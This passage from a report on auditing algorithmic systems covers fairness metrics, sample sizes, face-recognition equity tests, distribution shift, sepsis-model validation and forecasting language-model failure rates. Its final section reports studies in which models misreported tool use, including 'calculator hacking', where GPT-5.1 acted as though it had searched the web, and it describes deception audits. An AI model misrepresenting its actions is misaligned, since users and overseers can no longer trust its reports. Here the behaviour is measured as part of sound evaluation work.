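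*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for the scores themselves, without a threshold. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who have the condition. Let x be the average score of people with the condition and y the average score of people without it, and suppose both are the same in two groups. Then in each group:

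px + (1 − p)y = p

Many pairs of x and y satisfy this for a single value of p, but the only pair that satisfies it for two different values is x = 1 and y = 0, which describes a perfect system.

Even a perfect system wouldn't equalise selection rates. In the example, it would flag 300 people in group A and 100 in group B, for an impact ratio of 0.33. The system that makes mistakes has a higher ratio, 0.53, so the impact ratio is a poor measure of error. It is more useful in hiring, where the ground truth may reflect past discrimination. Under the US employment regulator's four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

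Auditors should check how a vendor has applied that rule. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between selection rates. Selection rates of 10% and 5% would pass that version, although their ratio is 0.5.

### How many cases a group needs

Each group's error rate should come with a confidence interval, usually a 95% interval, which means the method used to calculate it captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. If a group has 6 errors in 60 cases, its error rate is 10%, and the Wilson method, which works well for small samples, gives an interval of roughly 5% to 20%.

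A system can make no errors in a test and still have a nonzero error rate. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an auditor who sees no errors in 300 cases can't rule out a rate of 1%. In general, if there are no errors in n independent cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which covers the side effects of medical treatments, gives this "rule of three" for samples above 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, with n as the size of the subgroup.

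Detecting a gap between two groups takes more cases. For an 80% chance of finding a real gap between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling an error rate of 10% from one of 5% takes about 430 people per group, and telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300. When comparing false positive rates, only people without the condition count towards these totals. When comparing rates of missed cases, only people with the condition count, so if 10% of a group has it, reaching 430 means testing about 4,300 members of the group. Roy and colleagues conclude that the number of people with the condition in the smaller group, rather than the group's total size, limits what a comparison of missed cases can detect.

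*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes measuring bias by the number of cases needed to detect a gap, with fewer cases meaning a larger bias. A gap between 1% and 6% takes about 210 cases per group to detect, and a gap between 45% and 50% takes about 1,560, so the first would count as a much larger bias. This measures how easily a gap can be detected, not how many people it harms.

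Some groups are too small for an auditor to find a significant difference. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system rejects 30% of all applicants, it must reject at least 6 members of a group of 10 for the difference to be significant. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, even if the system rejects all of them.

Auditors can also miscount the cases they have. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares error rates only for groups with at least 30 people who have the condition and 30 who don't, but it counts each hospital stay as a person. In one comparison, the 43 and 31 stays came from only 38 and 24 patients. The paper also shows that a pass or fail can be fragile when the sample is small. Its criterion was a gap of 0.05. Running the same model with different numerical settings changed 6 of the 17 verdicts where the interval for the gap included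 0.05, and none of the 43 where it didn't.

### What 60 Black women can establish

The volunteers in the laboratory's face search test came from acting agencies and the police cadets. In 3,914 searches, the laboratory left the volunteer's own reference picture out of the database to simulate a search for someone who was not in it. The database held about 30,000 custody images for each of the six groups. The table shows the share of these searches that returned a false candidate.

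| People searched for | Volunteers | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% |
| Black men | 51 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Asian women | 53 | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% |
| Asian men | 45 | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% |
| White women | 82 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| White men | 86 | 0% | 0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

At 0.8, the rates by ethnicity were 0.04% for white, 4.0% for Asian and 5.5% for Black volunteers.

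The figure of 9.9% rests on roughly 590 searches for 60 women, about ten per volunteer. Searches for the same woman are not independent, because if one picture of her resembles a stranger in the database, the others may too. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, warn that researchers on face matching have often overlooked this dependence. The laboratory seems to have allowed for it, since its standard error of 2.6 percentage points is about twice what 590 independent searches would produce. The 590 searches are therefore about as informative as 130 independent ones.

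That standard error puts the true rate for women like these volunteers between about 5% and 15%. Even the low end is far above the 0.4% for Black men, so 60 women were enough to establish a large gap, though not its size within a factor of three.

The ratio between the rates for Black and white volunteers is even less certain. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, as it would if one person accounted for all the errors. Dividing 5.5% by 0.04% gives a factor of almost 140, but one more white volunteer with a false match could have halved it.

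The laboratory made 12 main comparisons between groups and decided it didn't need to correct for multiple testing. If there were no real differences, 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false finding. The Holm method, which Subbaswamy and colleagues used, corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. With that correction, the gaps in false positives between ethnic groups and between Black women and Black men remain significant (both p < 0.001), as does the gap between age groups (p = 0.005), but the overall gap between women and men (p = 0.025) does not.

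Black women's rate was zero across 590 searches at a threshold of 0.9. The rule of three puts the upper limit on that rate at 0.5% if the searches were independent and at 5% if each woman's searches always had the same result. The real limit is somewhere between. Other gaps remained at that threshold. When the person was in the database, the software found 99.0% of Asian men but only 83.0% of Black men.

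All these intervals allow only for chance, not for the differences between the volunteers and the people police search for.

### When a tester calls a system equitable

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), on the replacement for the current police software, lists three criteria for calling a system equitable: performance doesn't vary between groups, the variation is not statistically significant, or the variation is inconsequential for the people affected in real use. The criteria are joined with "or", so a system has to meet only one of them.

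The significance criterion is flawed because a smaller test is easier to pass. With ten volunteers in each group, hardly any gap would be significant, and almost any system would count as equitable. Correcting for multiple comparisons would make passing even easier, so the laboratory's decision not to correct was cautious. The variation criterion has a similar weakness when errors are rare. The Idemia algorithm made no errors on these images across a range of thresholds, but the upper limit for Black women is still the same 0.5% to 5%.

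A later test on the same 401 people shows the problem. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers software that compares faces in a street camera's video with a watchlist. At a threshold of 55, only three volunteers triggered a false alert: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. The laboratory wrote that this was too few for the variation to be significant, and called the system equitable at that threshold. If the software treated all groups alike, three false alerts would all fall on Asian or Black volunteers about one time in six, so the result is equally weak evidence of bias and of fairness. At a threshold of 50, there were enough false alerts to test. The variation was significant, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable.

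The public summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, reports that differences at 55 and 63 were not statistically significant. It mentions that the laboratory also considered 50 but omits the result, and it doesn't mention that only three people had false alerts at 55. Pete Fussey, a British professor, had already made a similar objection to a 2023 test of the Metropolitan Police's system. According to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, he argued that the sample was too small to support the force's claim of no significant bias at its chosen setting.

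The Corsight evaluation improves on the criteria in one way, by using a numerical threshold to judge whether a significant gap matters. College of Policing guidance suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000, and the laboratory treats a significant gap as a concern if the worst-affected group's rate exceeds that.

A better test would apply the same limit to every group, whether or not the gap is significant, and pass the system only if the whole interval for each group is below that limit. By the rule of three, passing requires about 3,000 independent cases per group with no false alerts. Testing against a watchlist ten times larger than the real one, as the laboratory did, reduces this to about 300, provided that false alerts rise in proportion to watchlist size.

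## Estimating live error rates for systems that score people

The false discovery rate rises when a condition is rarer in live use than in the test, even if the system's false positive and false negative rates stay the same. With p for prevalence, the formula is:

false discovery rate = (1 − p) × false positive rate / [(1 − p) × false positive rate + p × (1 − false negative rate)]

Suppose a system flags 90% of the people who have a condition and 10% of those who don't. Its false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who don't have the condition, is 10% if half the people in the test have the condition, but about 60% if only 7% of live cases do. If two groups have these same error rates, but 10% of live cases in one group and 4% in the other have the condition, the false discovery rate is 50% for the first group and about 73% for the second.

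Testers often include extra positive cases because they would otherwise have too few to study. The share of positive cases in training data can also differ from the share in live use, as it did for Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tried to avoid this mismatch in its scoring. Eleven teams built detectors for early neoplasia, an abnormal growth that can become cancer, in images of the oesophagus. The organisers scored the detectors at the ratio they expected in routine check-ups, 100 normal images for each image with neoplasia.

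One team's detector was set to a threshold that caught 90% of the neoplasia. On images where neoplasia was about a tenth as common as in the full set, 1.5% of its flags were correct, compared with 16.3% on the full set. Its score for ranking neoplasia above normal images was nearly the same in both cases (0.832 and 0.820), so someone who saw only that score would not have noticed the difference.

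Another team's detector was right in 1.1% of its flags, compared with 1.0% for flagging images at random. Low prevalence was one cause, but the detector's ranking score had also fallen, from about 0.95 on the team's own data to 0.77 on the organisers' images. Error rates can change as well as prevalence, and the prevalence formula is only as accurate as the error rates used in it.

### Three types of distribution shift

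The correction an auditor can make depends on what has changed between the test and live use. In the table, X is all the information the system has about a person, and Y is the ground truth. P(Y given X) is the chance that someone with those features has the condition.

| Type of shift | Formula | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) changes, P(Y given X) stays the same | The live patients are older than the test patients | Reweight the test cases to match the live mix |
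| Prevalence shift, or label shift | P(Y) changes, P(X given Y) stays the same | An outbreak makes a disease more common, but its symptoms stay the same | Keep the error rates and recalculate with the live prevalence |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) changes | Doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, so the same readings lead to a different diagnosis | None without new ground truth |

The outbreak example comes from *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), and the other two come from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026).

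A prevalence correction assumes that a condition can become more common while the features of people who have it stay the same. This is plausible when the condition causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives weather forecasting as a case where the assumption makes no sense, because today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain. Loan default is probably closer to the weather, so the correction would be hard to justify there.

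If only prevalence has changed, the auditor can estimate the live prevalence without any live ground truth. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes methods that need only the test results and the system's outputs on live cases. For a system that flags or doesn't flag, the calculation is:

live prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

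If the system from the start of this section flags 15.6% of live cases, the auditor would estimate the live prevalence as (15.6 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 7%. But if a new scanner has raised the false positive rate to 14% without anyone noticing, the true prevalence is about 2%, and the auditor still gets 7%.

If the method's assumption is false, collecting more live cases doesn't fix the estimate. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) reports a simulation that broke the assumption by making the live cases more spread out than the test cases. In small samples, the 90% confidence regions were wide enough to contain the true answer at least 90% of the time. In very large samples they contained it less often, because they had narrowed around the wrong answer.

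A new scanner changes P(X given Y), which *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) treats as a separate type of shift, called conditional shift. Butler and colleagues think shifts in healthcare combine more than one type more often than not, so an auditor who has found one type should keep looking for others.

### Reweighting the test to match live cases

Suppose 80% of test cases are young people, on whom the system is wrong 2% of the time, and 20% are old people, on whom it is wrong 10% of the time. The overall test error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. If 40% of live cases are young and 60% are old, and the error rate in each age group stays the same, the live error rate will be 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%.

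An auditor can get the same answer by giving each test case a weight. The live error rate is the sum, over all groups, of:

live share × error rate = test share × (live share / test share) × error rate

Weighting each test case by its group's live share divided by its test share turns an average over the test into an average over live cases. If young people make up 80% of the test but 40% of live cases, and old people make up the rest, each young person gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and each old person gets 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. If the system makes 16 errors on the young and 20 on the old in a test of 1,000 people, the weighted count is 16 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 = 68 errors per 1,000, or 6.8%.

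The price is precision, because the forecast now depends mainly on the 200 old people. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9) = 500

This is only a guide. In this example, errors are most common among the people with the largest weights, so the forecast is really about as precise as one from 380 unweighted cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.3% to 9.3%. If the test had included only 20 old people, the effective sample size would have been 55.

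With many features, there are too many groups to count. The auditor can instead train a classifier to tell live cases from test cases. If there are equal numbers of each and the classifier gives a case a 75% chance of being live, that case gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

Reweighting and the prevalence formula can give very different forecasts. A model from Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital records software, scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 31,951 hospitalisations at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston.

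| Age | Prevalence of sepsis | Share of sepsis caught | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 0.8% | 77.1% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 8.9% | 84.4% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 32.2% | 86.3% |
| All | 3.3% | 62.0% | 12.4% | 85.5% |

The model's flags are least reliable for the oldest patients because it wrongly flags almost a third of those who don't have sepsis. Sepsis is most common in this group, which by itself would make their flags the most reliable.

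In a hypothetical hospital, 10% of patients are under 34, 30% are 34 to 69, and 60% are older. If each age group had the same prevalence as at Tufts, the hospital's overall prevalence would be about 5.1%. An auditor who put that prevalence and the overall Tufts error rates into the formula would forecast 118 false alarms per 1,000 hospitalisations. Reweighting by age gives 206, so the hospital would need far more staff time than the simpler forecast implied.

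### When reweighting fails

Reweighting can't correct for people who are missing from the test. The hip fracture test in Adelaide excluded hips with metal implants, so its results can't be reweighted to a hospital whose patients include such cases. The auditor can still set limits on the overall error rate. If 5% of live cases belong to an untested group and the forecast error rate for the rest is 6.8%, the overall rate lies between 6.5%, if the system makes no errors in the untested group, and 11.5%, if it gets every case in that group wrong.

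Weights also can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded. For example, the old people at the live site may be frailer than those in the test. If frailty causes errors and is not in the data, the forecast will be too low even if the ages match.

Errors can also become more common within a group even when its members haven't changed. Butler and colleagues give the fictional example of a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators reweight the data, which hardly helps, then find that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient would produce different readings at each. The right remedy is to recalibrate the measurements. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without live ground truth commonly assume that P(Y given X) is unchanged, and addresses cases where the population and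 the quality of the data change together.

An auditor with labelled data from two test sites can test the method by using the data from one to forecast the error rate at the other, then comparing the forecast with the known result. A large miss is a good reason not to trust the same weights at the live site. A close match is weaker evidence that they will work there, since the live site may differ in a new way.

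### When only some cases have ground truth

Reweighting also requires ground truth for the test cases, which is often available only when an earlier decision revealed it. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a welfare office finds fraud only in the claims it investigates. These are called selective labels, and an error rate computed from them can be badly wrong for everyone else.

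Suppose a system predicts a blood result for 1,000 patients, half of whom look seriously ill. Doctors order the blood test for 400 of the 500 who look ill and 50 of the 500 who don't. The system errs on 5% of the patients who look ill and 20% of the others. Among the 450 patients with a result, it makes 20 + 10 = 30 errors, a rate of 6.7%. Its true error rate on all 1,000 patients is 12.5%.

The auditor can recover the true rate by dividing the errors found in each group by the chance that a patient in that group had the blood test, which gives 20 / 0.8 + 10 / 0.1 = 125 errors per 1,000. If 20% of patients at the live hospital look ill, compared with 50% in the test, the auditor then multiplies each group's result by its share of live patients divided by its share of test patients. This gives 25 × 0.2 / 0.5 + 100 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 170 errors per 1,000, or 17%.

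Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, prove that this double weighting gives the right answer under certain assumptions. It is unstable, though. In the example, ten errors stand for 160 of the 170. Their solution is a double machine learning estimator, which makes less use of the weights. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the labelled cases to predict how large the system's error will be for a patient with given features.
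2. Average those predictions over the live patients, which requires their features but not their ground truth.
3. Compare the predictions with the actual errors on the labelled cases, weight the differences as above, and add the weighted average to the forecast.

Suppose the model predicts an error rate of 15% for patients who don't look ill, when the true rate is 20%. The forecast after the second step is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%. But among the 50 such patients with a blood result, the model predicted 7.5 errors and there were 10. Each of these patients has a weight of 10 × 1.6 = 16, so the 2.5 extra errors add 40 errors per 1,000 patients, which raises the forecast to the correct 17%. If the predictions had been right, mistakes in the weights would not have mattered. When the predictions and the weights are both somewhat wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two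 mistakes, so it is usually small. The auditor has to fit the models on different cases from those used for the final estimate.

The method relies on four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of whom to test has nothing to do with the result.
- Patients with the same recorded features have the same chance of the condition at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of being tested.
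- Every kind of live patient also appears in the original data, and not too rarely.

The auditor can't confirm the first two assumptions from the data. In the example, the correction works only if the records show which patients looked ill. If doctors judged this at the bedside and didn't record it, the auditor can't calculate the weights. In police face search, the third assumption probably fails outright. When a search returns no candidate, officers have nobody to investigate, so they rarely learn whether the person was in the database.

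Ulichney and Coston tried the estimator on intensive care records from US hospitals. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age, race and ethnicity. They first simulated the outcomes so that they would know the model's true error. In the simulation, older patients were both more likely to have the condition and less likely to have a label. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Methods that corrected for only the patient mix or only the missing labels could be quite inaccurate, although at some hospitals one of them had a typical error similar to that of their estimator.

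The researchers then used real results for four laboratory measures, such as a marker of heart damage. These results existed only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. For some measures, the error in the original hospital's labelled cases was significantly lower than the new estimate for the live hospital. Nobody knows which figure was right, because the untested patients have no results. In further simulations, every method became biased when an unrecorded factor influenced both who was tested and the outcome, or when patients with the same features had a different risk at the new hospital.

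These experiments measured the average gap between predicted risk and outcome. An auditor can use the same method to estimate a false positive rate. The auditor estimates the share of the deployed system's patients whom it wrongly flags and the share who don't have the condition, then divides the first by the second.

### A correction that made triage less safe

Correcting for prevalence can improve the average result while making the most serious error more common. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show this in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, using models that predict whether a lung cancer patient will die within two years. They applied models trained on one group of patients to 123 others, of whom 28 (22.8%) had died within that time.

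Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to set a threshold so that the system's answer includes the true outcome in, say, 90% of cases. The answer can be "will survive", "will die", both or neither. In this audit, the system releases a patient without human review if its answer is "will survive" alone, and sends everyone else to a doctor.

Li and colleagues randomly split the 123 patients into three parts and repeated this 200 times. In each split, they used 31 patients to estimate the new prevalence and shift all the scores to match it, another 31 to set the threshold, and the remaining 61 to see whom the system would have released. Using the same patients for two of these steps could have made the result look better than it was, because the scores or the threshold would already have been fitted to them.

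One model, which used clinical data, released no patients from doctors' review before the correction. Afterwards, doctors had to review only 42.5% of patients, and the model's answers still included the truth 91% of the time. But on average the system would have released 39% of the patients who went on to die. About 15% of the "low-risk" patients it released died within two years, compared with 23% of all patients.

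The 90% target allowed this because it covers all patients together. It permits wrong answers for 10% of patients, and all of those patients could be among the 22.8% who die. The target therefore guarantees a correct answer for only 1 − 0.10 / 0.228 = 56% of the patients who die.

Setting a separate threshold for patients who died reduced the share of them released to 1.7%, but only because doctors then had to review 96% of all patients. At the 90% target, a separate threshold needs at least nine deaths among the patients used to set it. Across random splits, a sample of 31 patients contained seven deaths on average, and about three quarters of the samples contained fewer than nine. At this death rate, an auditor would need 55 patients for a 90% chance of having enough deaths. For a condition that 1% of people have, the auditor would need about 1,300 people.

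The 39% comes from repeated splits of the same 123 people and varied widely between splits, so it is not a forecast for any hospital. The correction also wasn't always the cause, since with or without it, a second model, which used features of the patients' scans, released about 41% of those who died. Auditors can still use the same design anywhere, and should always count how many people with the condition the system clears.

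### Forecasts without live ground truth

Ground truth can take years to arrive, as it does when a system predicts two-year survival, so auditors have a strong incentive to estimate error rates without it. The simplest approach uses the system's own confidence. If a system is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, and likewise at every other level, its average confidence on live cases equals its accuracy on them.

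Most systems don't meet that condition. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and that the usual adjustments work poorly when one outcome is rare, as is common in medical images. An adjustment based on test cases may also stop working on live ones, as frequently happens under covariate shift, according to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026).

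*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares several such methods and finds that those based on confidence tend to underestimate the live error rate under shift, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. The same is probably true in medicine and policing, though they are very different from radar, because a model can be confident when it is wrong. For example, the chest X-ray model that had learned to look for drains could be very confident that a patient without a drain had healthy lungs. A method that did better on radar compares the mix of the system's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. When the system scores people, a change in prevalence might look like a rise in errors under this method.

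Disagreement between models also puts a lower limit on their error rates. If two models give different yes-or-no answers in 8% of cases, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates average at least 4%. The average could be higher, because both models may be wrong on the same case. For example, two models trained on the same X-rays could both have learned to look for drains.

No method can remove this problem entirely. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if any kind of shift is possible, two live populations can look identical without ground truth and still have different correct answers. More unlabelled cases describe the people better but can't show which of the two populations they come from. Methods that work without live ground truth do so by assuming that some kinds of shift don't occur.

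A model's confidence and the disagreement between several models are more useful when combined with a small labelled sample. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use part of such a sample to train a second model that predicts where the original one will be wrong, and use the rest for calibration. The second model's inputs can include both confidence and disagreement. This approach needs no assumption about the kind of shift, because the labelled cases come from the live population.

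### Labelling a local sample

An auditor can forecast a live error rate most directly by running the system on a random sample of cases from the place that will use it, establishing the ground truth, and counting the errors. About 380 of these cases would be as informative as the 1,000 reweighted test cases in the earlier example, and the auditor wouldn't have to assume that error rates within each age group stay the same. The sample can come from past records, so the auditor can do this before release.

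Estimating a false negative rate from a random sample requires labelling more cases when the condition is rare. Measuring a rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 people with the condition. At a prevalence of 7%, that means labelling about 2,000 random cases. Reweighting is still useful for deciding which groups to sample more heavily.

A local check of Epic's sepsis model found that it performed much worse than Epic had reported. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the first version when a University of Michigan team published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, and 88% of those alerts were false. Its ranking score was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing,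 compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Much of the gap came from the labels used as ground truth. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned partly to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Reweighting Epic's test cases could not have revealed the problem, because the labels recorded billing and treatment rather than sepsis itself.

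University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a later study, which found that the first version of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. So its error rates changed along with prevalence, but the prevalence formula assumes they stay the same.

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The second version's ranking score was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the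 original in all four systems. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a review of published validations found an average of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that these validations mostly covered its first-generation models.

The new version is clearly better, but its results still don't transfer from one hospital to another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

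These results also allow a test of the prevalence formula. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model caught 60% of cases with a false positive rate of 4%. An auditor who applied those rates to Michigan's prevalence of 4.1% would forecast a false discovery rate of about 61% there. The actual figure was 87%, because the threshold that caught 60% of cases in Michigan had a false positive rate of 17%.

Local results can also overstate a model's accuracy. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model can't score them reliably. In Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so a model that caught 60% of the rest caught only about 42% of the total. The hospitals were also already acting on the alerts, which may have made the model look more accurate. An alert may have prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics,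 which are part of the team's definition of sepsis. The team found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests the effect was small.

Clinicians at Tufts didn't see the scores during the test, so alerts could not influence the diagnoses. The result depended on what the researchers counted. Tuttle and colleagues found about 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospitalisation once, and 24 when they checked the model every hour and asked whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

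## Forecasting failure rates for language models and agents

Reweighting a test to match live use works only if the test cases resemble live ones. The prompts in a language model test often don't, because testers write many of them to provoke failures or pick real conversations in which an earlier model gave a bad reply.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on difficult prompts picked from real conversations and how often it failed in ordinary ChatGPT use.

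| Type of failure | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The rate on difficult prompts was about 330 times the live rate for harassment, 1,200 times for violence and 60 times for sexual content, so no single factor converts one rate into the other. Of the three categories, sexual content had the lowest rate on difficult prompts but the highest live rate.

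Failure rates on difficult prompts can even move in the opposite direction from failure rates in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of difficult prompts on which the model helped with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

Prompts chosen because an older model failed on them can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of prompts, independently of each other. If the testers keep only the prompts on which the old model failed, the old model fails on all of them and the new one on 5%, although neither is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its difficult prompts as cases that existing models handled badly, and cautions that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

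### What an audit's failure rate refers to

Auditors increasingly use language models to write the test conversations, play the user and judge the replies. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) measured how much the result depends on these choices in an audit of GPT-5.5 for deception. A model wrote five scenarios for each combination of six kinds of deception and four situations, such as a user who starts from a false premise, making 120 in all. Another model, Grok-4.3, played the user for six turns. GPT-5.5 then judged the transcripts and passed 82% of them.

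Repeating the conversations with the same settings gave pass rates between 82% and 87%. When GPT-5.5 played the user instead of Grok-4.3, the pass rate rose above 90%. When only the judge changed, the pass rate on the original transcripts was 80% with Opus-4.7 and 95% with Grok-4.3. Asking the GPT-5.5 judge for stronger evidence before failing a transcript raised the pass rate from about 80% to more than 90%.

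The GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 judges also disagreed on individual transcripts, although their overall results differed by only two percentage points. Of the 36 transcripts that at least one judge failed, both failed only 10. The ranking of the models depended on the judge as well. GPT-5.5 led Opus-4.7 by 82% to 64% when GPT-5.5 was the judge, but Opus-4.7 led by 97% to 80% when Opus-4.7 was the judge.

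The number of rules also matters, because a transcript fails if it breaks any of them. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of honest transcripts on each of ten independent rules, it will fail 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of honest transcripts.

The 82% therefore applies to the conversations this design produces. Fogliato and colleagues argue that extending it to real users requires defining a target population and either sampling from it or giving a "bridging argument" that connects the audit to it. Running 12,000 scenarios instead of 120 would only give a more precise figure for the same artificial conversations. If auditors knew how often real users start from a false premise, they could reweight the four situations, but they would still have to assume that the scenarios within each situation resemble what users write.

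### Replaying past conversations

Deployment simulation avoids much of this problem by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues used it as follows:

1. **Sample past conversations.** Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. **Regenerate the next reply.** Have the unreleased model answer the message, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
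3. **Look for new failures.** Run an automated audit of the replies to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. **Fix the graders.** Add any new kinds to the list, write grading instructions for each, and stop changing them.
5. **Forecast the rates.** Use the share of replies that each grader flags as the forecast for real use.
6. **Check after release.** Run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

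The search for new failures can find behaviour that appears nowhere in the original conversations. GPT-5.1, for example, introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The audit found this behaviour when the team later replayed older conversations through GPT-5.1, so it would have caught the failure before release. This is limited evidence that the audit would find other new failures, because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only new failure the team knew of in the period.

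A fixed grader can still be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1 good reply in 10,000, it adds 10 failures per 100,000 replies, which is close to the measured rate of several failures in this study. These false alarms appear in both the forecast and the outcome, so the forecast can look accurate despite them.

The replay also covers only one reply. The earlier turns come from a conversation with the old model, and the user might have written something different in response to the new one. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

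### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). It tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content or harmful treatment of vulnerable users, and the rest were mostly dishonest behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. The table shows the rates for seven of the 20, per 100,000 replies.

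| Type of failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
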